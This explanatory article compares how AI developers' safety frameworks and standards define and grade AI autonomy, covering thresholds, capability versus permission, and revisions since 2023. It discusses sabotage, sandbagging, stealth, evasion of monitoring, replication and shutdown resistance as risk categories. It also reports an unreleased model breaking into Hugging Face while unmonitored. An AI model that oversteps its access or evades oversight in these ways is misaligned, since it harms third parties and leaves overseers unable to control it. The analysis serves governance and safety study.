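# Inconsistent terms for AI autonomy levels in developers' safety frameworks, agent taxonomies and standards

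## What does "autonomy" mean in AI safety documents?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy is roughly the degree to which a system acts without a person directing it. AI developers, researchers, standards bodies and governments all grade it, and they attach consequences to the grades. For example, a developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model can do certain work unaided, and a company may let a product act alone only after a risk review. But some grade what a system could do by itself, others how much its owner allows it to do, and others how closely anyone is watching it, so two reviewers can correctly give the same system opposite ratings.

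### Agents, safety frameworks and thresholds

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent combines a model with software that lets it act, for instance by running code, filling in web forms or sending messages. The term has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a compound software system that contains one or more models and acts within an environment. Developers write most of their safety rules about models, while whoever deploys an agent usually decides what it may do.

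A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and so is not a neutral source, but its comparison is based on long extracts from them. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, and nine contain capability thresholds.

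A capability threshold is a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a clear early account, presents this as an if-then rule: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development when they are not ready. Its example is a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or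 even keep it.

Nobody can directly test whether a model meets the "if" condition, because the decisive experiment would mean building the weapon. Testers instead use easier substitutes, such as biology and chemistry questions, and reason that a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold. A good score is weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold, so some developers leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that a model is close.

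Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under the framework, a finding that takes much less evidence than proving a model has them. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

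At least one framework has loosened the "then" half. Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since July 2026, keeps thresholds but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

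### Four quantities

Giving four concepts separate names clears up much of the confusion. *Autonomous capability* is what a system could accomplish without human help if allowed to try. *Granted autonomy* is how much the deployer lets the system do without asking, which is a design choice. *Exercised autonomy* is how independently the system acts in practice, as observed in records of its use. *Oversight* is the means by which people direct, approve, monitor, correct or stop the system.

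A programmer might use a coding model to fix a backlog of bugs. In the afternoon, she runs it with a setting that makes it wait for her approval before every command. In the evening, she turns the setting off and goes home, leaving the model and its tools unchanged.

| Quantity | Afternoon, approval for every command | Overnight, no approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous capability | Whatever the model can do unaided | The same | None |
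| Granted autonomy | Propose commands, run none unasked | Run any command the tools allow | Rises |
| Exercised autonomy | One command at a time | Perhaps hours of unbroken work | Usually rises |
| Oversight | A decision before each act | A log to read next morning | Changes in kind, and here weakens |

Only capability stays the same throughout, so a tester should reach the same verdict on the model in the afternoon and at midnight. Permission, independence and oversight often change together, but they can also change separately. If the model meets an ambiguous instruction at nine in the evening and stops to ask, it sits idle until morning, with full permission but hardly any independence. If the programmer had stayed to watch the screen, ready to interrupt, the model would have had the same permission but much closer oversight.

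A similar pattern appears at large scale in the records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. They gave the agent more freedom to act and shifted from approving actions beforehand to intervening while it worked.

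Exercised autonomy also rose in Claude Code's longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, the time Claude Code works before it stops, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The long turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, as they should have if capability alone drove them. This is decent evidence that exercised autonomy depends on more than capability. However, it comes from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software, and turn length is a crude measure because a faster model finishes sooner.

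METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more latitude than they exercise in practice, but its researchers warn that METR's figure is not directly comparable with the 45 minutes, because METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a human, while the 45 minutes are elapsed time.

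### Separating capability from permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". To illustrate this, they sketch five versions of an agent with the same computer-using model, tools and machine. Each version receives the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, but gives the user a different role. In the first, the user plans the work while the agent suggests search queries and code completions. In the last, the agent finds the literature, analyses the data and writes the report, and the user has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. These cases are imagined, but the claim is only that autonomy can vary while capability stays the same, and the approval setting in Claude Code is a real example.

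They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking it.

This leads to an objection to several safety frameworks, which have used the ability to complete some multi-step task alone, such as earning revenue, as a threshold. If one agent earns the money by itself and another succeeds only after a user clicks "approve", a pass-or-fail test would rate the second one safer, although in practice the risks are similar. The objection seems right, at least for tests that allow no human help.

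As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no user, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes. The least involvement it needs sets its autonomy level. But an agent can fail the first round because it lacks the skill or because its designers made it wait for permission. The procedure can give the same level in both cases, so it mixes skill with permission, which the essay set out to separate. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes scoring the orchestration code that runs the agent, without running it. This comes closer to measuring what the designers permit, though Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how agent and user interact.

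In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) propose rating each agent on two scales, one for what it can do and one for what it is permitted to do. Reviewers assess capability first, and the result sets a ceiling on permission. They then consider the potential harm, whether it could be reversed and who would be accountable for it, and choose a permission level at or below the ceiling. An application that remains too risky even at the lowest level goes back for redesign. The analogy is with an employee who is able to do a job but still needs approval.

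Two systems in use at the company illustrate the method. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole repair unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The method lets the company tighten or loosen either system's permissions without reassessing its capability. The evidence is thin, because Zheng and colleagues describe only two systems, both at the firm that devised the scales, and defer the question of how consistently different teams would assign the levels.

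The separation has limits, because an agent's capability bounds how much permission anyone can sensibly grant it. An owner can leave a weak agent alone with a production database, but this gives the agent more room for error without making it more skilled. The bound depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues tie each level of capability to a highest level of permission, while Feng and colleagues observe that a less capable agent can work alone on simple, well-scoped tasks. These positions are compatible only if reviewers judge capability against the specific task.

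A more serious difficulty is that a capable system may be able to get around whatever enforces its permissions and do more than it was allowed to. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". With such a model, the programmer's approval setting is weak evidence of what the model will do. Theft can also make permissions ineffective because, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out, anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove the restrictions. The best reason for safety frameworks to grade capability is probably that it determines what a system can do if its permissions fail.

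However, developers do not define autonomy strictly by capability. One threshold in the current Anthropic policy covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. A company could reach that threshold by giving the same model more access.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Terms for autonomy can clash in three ways, each needing a different fix. In the mildest case, documents use different words for the same thing. Google's "Critical Capability Level" and Amazon's "Critical Capability Threshold", which METR sets side by side, both refer to a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A crosswalk, a table that maps one scheme's terms onto another's, is enough to resolve this.

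Using one word for different things misleads readers more than using different words for the same thing, because nothing alerts them to the difference. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft's framework includes "advanced autonomy" among the capabilities it covers, so autonomy there is something a model has. Anthropic's researchers write in their study of Claude Code that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system", and they treat it as a feature of each deployment. Matching the two documents' terms by name would therefore equate an ability with a pattern of use.

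Developers can also refer to the same quantity but set different thresholds for it. Google and Anthropic each have a threshold for AI that fully automates the work of AI researchers, and each includes a cost condition. Google requires costs "approximately comparable" to those of the human team, while Anthropic accepts costs within a factor of five. A system that did the work at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's cost condition but presumably not Google's. Better definitions would make that difference easier to see, but one of the companies would have to change its threshold to remove it.

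## Which words do AI developers use for autonomy risks?

Most AI developers divide autonomy risk into narrower dangers rather than setting a single threshold for it. These dangers include a trusted system sabotaging its owner's work, a model hiding its actions from the people overseeing it, and a model copying itself onto other machines. Developers differ in how they divide these risks and in what duties they attach to each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most detailed schemes, and all three revised or added to theirs in 2026.

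### Anthropic: sabotage by trusted systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The current version is 3.4, from July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on a page it updated on December 2.

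The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that are heavily relied on, have access to sensitive assets and have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these features must make it plausible that the systems could use sabotage to irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the nearest cases to arise inside AI companies, where a widely used model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Cases involving government systems may follow.

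At this stage, the threshold covers what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", deliberately or inadvertently, regardless of whether they have any wish to do harm. Capability alone does not determine whether the threshold is met, so Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold".

Anthropic does not define "moderate", and it concedes that it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Deciding whether a model has crossed this one therefore requires judgement. The word "plausible" sets a low bar, which makes an early finding more likely, but two careful reviewers could still disagree about the same model.

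Once systems reach the threshold, Anthropic's main duty is to report on them. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it plans to describe the systems' capabilities and propensities (what they tend to do), its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. If Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company could pose misalignment risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

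Anthropic also recommends a more demanding standard than this plan for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out this kind of sabotage. While the danger is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rely on what the models cannot do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably also need to restrict what models can access, review their code, monitor them and show that they lack a tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continually but does not guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

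Crossing the misalignment threshold does not automatically lead to a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises outside review of Risk Reports whose public versions leave out important information. However, both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research, so a model could cross the misalignment threshold without triggering either. Anthropic partly addresses this gap by saying it would strongly consider pausing in other cases and by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in governing the company, request an outside review.

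The misalignment threshold has no AI Safety Level. Anthropic found that listing controls in advance for each future level of capability was too rigid, so it now uses "AI Safety Level" only for safeguards already in place, such as its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. As a result, the policy does not rank its four thresholds, including misalignment, on a scale.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 places misalignment under an "autonomy threat model" (a threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about). The report uses "autonomy" as the name of the whole risk, whereas in the policy autonomous operation is one part of the threshold, alongside reliance, access and subterfuge.

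### OpenAI: levels for some dangers, research for others

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The levels apply only to the three Tracked Categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI's name for automated AI research).

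OpenAI makes a risk a Tracked Category only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to identify a plausible path to harm and measure the capability closely. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI places most autonomy risks in its Research Categories instead. These cover capabilities that need more study, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

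One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. Its severity level comes from the Tracked Categories. An agent that ran a warehouse alone for a month would be highly autonomous in the everyday sense but would not meet the definition, because running a warehouse is not a route to severe harm.

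Autonomous replication and adaptation is a separate category, covering a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts, whether on instruction or on its own initiative. It applies only if these activities together amount to severe harm and the model can carry them out without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. The second condition prevents double counting, but it also excludes what may be the most obvious case. A model that spread by breaking into other people's servers would be using its cyber skills, so it would seem to belong under cybersecurity. The category would still cover something like a model that earns or swindles money and rents its own computers.

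Sandbagging means that a model performs differently in safety tests than in real conditions, which makes the test results misleading. Undermining safeguards covers a model deceiving its overseers, colluding with the models meant to monitor it, or planting weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI defines both by "ability and propensity", but defines long-range autonomy and replication by ability alone. Establishing sandbagging would therefore require evidence of how the model is inclined to behave as well as of its skill. The remaining Research Category concerns nuclear and radiological threats.

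None of these categories has levels, and OpenAI lists only "potential" responses to them. For replication, the response is to make it a Tracked Category, which amounts to a plan to write a threshold later. For sandbagging, it is to find a test that overcomes the problem or else assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability. For the other two, if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment and a case for its safeguards that holds up against any tendency of the model to undermine them.

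Autonomy thus has consequences mainly when it accompanies another danger, as in the cybersecurity category. OpenAI reasons that a model with High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the technical barriers around it, including monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally. An equally autonomous model rated below High in all three categories would face no comparable requirement. This is defensible if autonomy is harmless without dangerous skills, but less so if the tests for those skills are wrong.

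In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In the terms of OpenAI's safety framework, the breach involved long-range autonomy and perhaps the undermining of safeguards, but the framework had no levels for either category.

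OpenAI responded differently. It had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that samples every token (the small units of text a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, and for all use of Astra with tools. The rule depends on the model's capability and has no separate condition for autonomy.

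OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing terms, designating Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The rewrite does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the published text is still version 2, from April 2025.

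### OpenAI's second vocabulary

Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had another set of terms, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this document to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach. The newer document has three tiers instead of High and Critical, and loss of control is a separate category.

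OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category also includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The tiers combine two kinds of ability:

| Tier | Skill at tasks | Ability to deceive and evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
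| 2 | Broadly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, with some weak spots | Can reliably evade many detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion of human control, or rule it out |

A model might match the Tier 2 description in one column but not the other. For example, it might do an expert's work on a large software project but be poor at hiding anything. OpenAI gives no rule for deciding which column counts, so someone who read "Tier 2" in a report could not tell whether the model had both abilities or the company had chosen the higher tier out of caution. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says that they may change substantially.

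In other areas, the two OpenAI documents match closely. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the description of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical. The same is true of cybersecurity, with small changes. A short crosswalk between the tiers and levels would cover both areas. Loss of control has no single equivalent in the *Preparedness Framework*, where the nearest material is spread across self-improvement and several Research Categories that have no levels.

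The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, far below the older one's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk can therefore be "severe" in one OpenAI document and too small for the other. OpenAI acknowledges the overlap and explains that its own framework may define terms differently from the law. Anyone who quotes an OpenAI risk level now needs to say which document it comes from.

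The tiers carry a more general duty than High and Critical do. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. The tier is one factor in that decision. For a Critical model, by contrast, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

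### Google: stealth as a lesser level

Google's main term is the Critical Capability Level. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has five of these levels and was still the newest edition in late September. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one cyberattacks and one harmful manipulation. The other two cover machine learning research and development, Google's name for automated AI research.

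The April revision also introduced a lower class, the Tracked Capability Level, for capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One of the two levels in this class is a milder version of the weapons level. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is Google's threshold for misalignment and covers models that the company cannot rule out as a serious threat to human control. A model has situational awareness if it can work out facts about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

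OpenAI uses "tracked" for its more closely watched class, whereas Google uses it for its less severe one. OpenAI's Tracked Categories have binding levels, and its Research Categories do not. A reader of both companies' documents could easily equate Google's tracked level for stealth with an OpenAI Tracked Category, although OpenAI has no binding level for stealth.

Google previously covered this danger under "instrumental reasoning", meaning reasoning about the means to a goal, which might include deceiving people who stand in the way. That part of version 3.0 was exploratory. In version 3.1, Google merged it with machine learning research into a single domain and gave it the tracked level. Misalignment now has a firmer place in the process, but at a lower grade than weapons or cyberattacks. Google may consider stealth most dangerous when combined with research ability, since it describes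 the research levels as a risk factor for several kinds of severe harm, including misalignment.

Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for models that reach a Critical Capability Level, but not for models at the lower grade, a tracked level. It also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model is approaching a level, only for the critical levels. At the stealth level, Google must still judge that the risk of significant harm remaining after its safeguards is acceptable before it deploys a model externally or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. This requirement does not apply to further development.

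Google can also satisfy the requirement by accepting the risk, if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make misalignment dangerous. A very stealthy model with a good record could therefore pass without additional safeguards. That is reasonable if testers can measure propensities well, but much less so if the model can conceal them, which is the ability this level concerns. Google's wording does allow a cautious reading, since "very unlikely" is a demanding standard.

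Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical and the tracked weapons levels separately. The same part of the report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which is close to what OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI makes it a category of risk, while Google's report uses it as a check on whether another test is believable. Both treatments are sensible, but a search of Google's report for "sandbagging" could miss this section.

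At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached a level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This criticism applies more strongly to stealth and misalignment than to most other dangers, because the deciding terms ("moderate", "cannot rule out", "very unlikely") leave so much to the judgement of the person applying them.

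### The same agent under different rules

A hypothetical developer uses an agent on its own software. The agent can work for several days without help and has permission to change the code that trains the next model. In tests, it sometimes slips small flaws past human reviewers, but they often catch it. Its skills in biology, cyberattacks and AI research are modest.

Under Anthropic's policy, the agent has probably reached the misalignment threshold, because the company relies on it, it has access to something sensitive, and sabotage is at least plausible. Anthropic would have to describe the risk in its next Risk Report. If the company withdrew the agent's access to the training code, the agent might drop below the threshold even though the model had not changed.

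Under Google's framework, access does not affect the level. Testers would ask whether the agent is stealthy enough that they cannot rule out that it could undermine human control, and a record of frequent failure might let them rule this out. If they could not, the access would matter at the next step, because it would help make this a high-risk internal deployment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would assign the agent no level. The agent might count as evidence in the Research Categories, but a model below High in every Tracked Category does not need a misalignment report. In the company's other framework, the agent would fall somewhere between Tier 1 and Tier 2 for loss of control, depending on how heavily the assessors weighed its failed deceptions.

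These verdicts do not contradict each other, because the companies answered different questions about the agent. But if a journalist accurately reported that it "meets the threshold" at one company and "has no rating" at another, most readers would conclude that the second company's agent was safer.

### Shorter schemes at other companies

Besides these three, METR's comparison covers Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Most of their policies are shorter and cover autonomy in a few lines or not at all. The descriptions below are based on the 2024 and 2025 editions. Some of these companies may have issued newer ones, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

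Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 tracks "advanced autonomy", meaning a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Microsoft rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, requires safeguards at the upper two levels, and says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. This measure of autonomous capability is broad because it puts general office work and AI research on a single scale, while Google and OpenAI give AI research its own category. OpenAI later chose the same title for its own framework, so citations need the company's name as well as the title.

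Amazon's nearest equivalent is narrower. One of its three Critical Capability Thresholds covers AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. The other two concern weapons and cyberattacks. None of the three covers a model that evades its overseers but cannot do research. Amazon commits not to deploy a model that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards.

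Meta's 2025 framework had thresholds only for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, with three grades of risk. Meta would release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards, withhold a high-risk one and stop developing a critical-risk one. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, also began with biological and cyber threats. Under both frameworks, a highly independent model would matter only if it made one of those harms more likely, for example by running a cyberattack from start to finish.

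Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is unusual in naming autonomous replication and adaptation as a danger to test for, along with AI research, cyberattacks and possibly biological weapons. Under its 2024 policy, this testing would start once its models passed a set score on public coding benchmarks. If they passed it before the dangerous-capability tests were ready, Magic would halt development until the tests were ready. Unlike most thresholds, this one is easy to check, but it measures coding skill, which is only a proxy for the dangers.

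xAI took an approach to loss of control that has no parallel in the larger schemes. In its framework of August 2025, the condition for deployment was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models make statements they have otherwise shown to be false in their own view. Anyone who runs the benchmark can check the result. But the number describes a propensity under test conditions, and it is hard to see why a model that lied 45% of the time would be under control, or why a scrupulously honest one could not do serious damage. A precise threshold is no better than the connection between the measure and the danger.

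NVIDIA grades what a model is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. Its initial assessment scores a model's risk from 1 to 5 based on the model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, and higher scores lead to closer review. Of all these schemes, it is the closest to the practice of companies that deploy agents, which can rate the same model differently in different products. An NVIDIA score therefore does not correspond well to a Google or Microsoft level, which is supposed to stay the same whichever product uses the model.

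Naver, a South Korean company, treats loss of control and misuse as the two main kinds of risk. Cohere focuses on security and on risks in its business customers' particular uses.

None of the twelve developers METR covers is Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also develops models, published the closest Chinese counterpart to their frameworks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that developers should not cross, which produces green, yellow and red zones. Loss of control is one of its main risk areas, and the laboratory's accompanying tests include self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory therefore addresses replication more directly than most of the Western companies do, although a research institute is in a different position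 from a company deciding whether to delay a commercial product.

### Missing thresholds for replication and loss of control

The clearest gap in these frameworks is their coverage of replication. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, G42, xAI and NVIDIA have no separate threshold for it in the texts described here. OpenAI defines it carefully but has set no level for it. Only Magic and Shanghai AI Laboratory single it out for testing as a danger in itself, and Magic's policy is the oldest of the group.

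The lack of a replication threshold is partly deliberate. Anthropic once had one but concluded that the abilities it described did not call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI does not track the risk because it considers its account of the danger too immature. A model that could replicate might also reach another threshold first, such as one for cyber capabilities, and companies may test for replication without having a threshold for it. But most of these frameworks do not specify what a developer must do if it finds only that a model can copy itself and keep running on rented computers.

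Loss of control is harder to count because some frameworks address it without using the term. OpenAI's newer framework and xAI's framework use the term and attach a measure to it. Anthropic's sabotage threshold and Google's stealth level cover important routes to the same outcome under other names. Amazon, Meta and G42 have no threshold for it under any name, and Microsoft's autonomy category measures how much a model can do alone, not whether people could still stop it. A keyword count would leave out Anthropic and Google, whose treatments are among the more developed.

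The table shows how each company handles autonomy risks in particular, leaving aside its thresholds for weapons and other misuse.

| Developer | Term | Quantity graded | Number of levels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3.4, July 2026) | Capability or usage threshold | Capability, access and reliance together | One for misalignment | Account of the risk in a Risk Report; a strong argument against sabotage is recommended to the industry |
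| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2, April 2025) | Research Category | Capability, in two cases with propensity | None | More research; extra safeguards work if the model is High or Critical elsewhere |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Risk tier | Skill at tasks and ability to deceive | Three, mostly exploratory | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google (3.1, April 2026) | Tracked Capability Level | Stealth and situational awareness | One for misalignment | Acceptable remaining risk, or very unlikely dangerous propensities, before external or high-risk internal use |
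| Microsoft (2025) | Tracked capability | Ability to do expert work alone | Four | Safeguards at high and critical; pause if they are not enough |
| Amazon (2025) | Critical Capability Threshold | Ability to automate AI research | One | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| Magic (2024) | Threat model | Replication and AI research, with coding scores as the trigger | One trigger | Dangerous-capability tests; halt if they are not ready |
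| xAI (2025) | Deployment criterion | Rate of lying on a benchmark | One | No deployment unless the rate is below half |
| NVIDIA (2025) | Risk score | Capability, use and granted autonomy | Five | Closer review at higher scores |
| Meta (2025) | Risk threshold | Nothing specific to autonomy | None for autonomy | None for autonomy alone |
| G42 (2025) | Capability threshold | Nothing specific to autonomy | None for autonomy | None for autonomy alone |
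| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Yellow and red lines | Replication, deception and uncontrolled research, among others | Two lines, three zones | Tighter controls past yellow; suspension past red |

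## How have the developers' terms changed since 2023?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the laboratory that writes Google's framework) all began with a threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Between October 2024 and April 2025, each company either removed that threshold or moved it to a list that creates no firm obligations, and each gave a different reason. They also renamed, split or regrouped many of their other terms for autonomy, so a rating from 2024 may not mean the same as one from 2026 that sounds identical.

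### Anthropic: from threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. In version 2.0, from October 2024, the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the required standard of protection would not rise automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company chose the original threshold to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

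The same revision restricted the term "AI Safety Level", which had covered both classes of models and sets of safeguards, to safeguards alone. Anthropic made the change so that it could attach protections to particular capabilities instead of a whole class of model. This is sensible, because a model can be dangerous in biology and unremarkable elsewhere, but it means that levels from before and after the change are not directly comparable. In early 2024, calling something an "ASL-2 model" was partly a claim about what it could do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company would apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that it could not show to be well below the thresholds, so a higher level might reflect uncertainty about a model's abilities rather than proof of them. A chart of Anthropic's safety levels since 2023 would therefore not be a reliable record of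 rising capability.

Version 2.1, from March 2025, also split the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had added the previous October, into two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic meant the revision to clarify which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards, but the numbering could wrongly suggest that each threshold required the ASL with the same number. The weapons thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 did match ASL-3 and ASL-4, but AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, along with a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security.

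In the same revision, Anthropic conceded that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". To avoid needless complexity, it dropped its earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped prescribing controls for future levels. It had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. It explained that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not resolve this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

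Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes SL5, its top grade for the security of model weights, as "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent.

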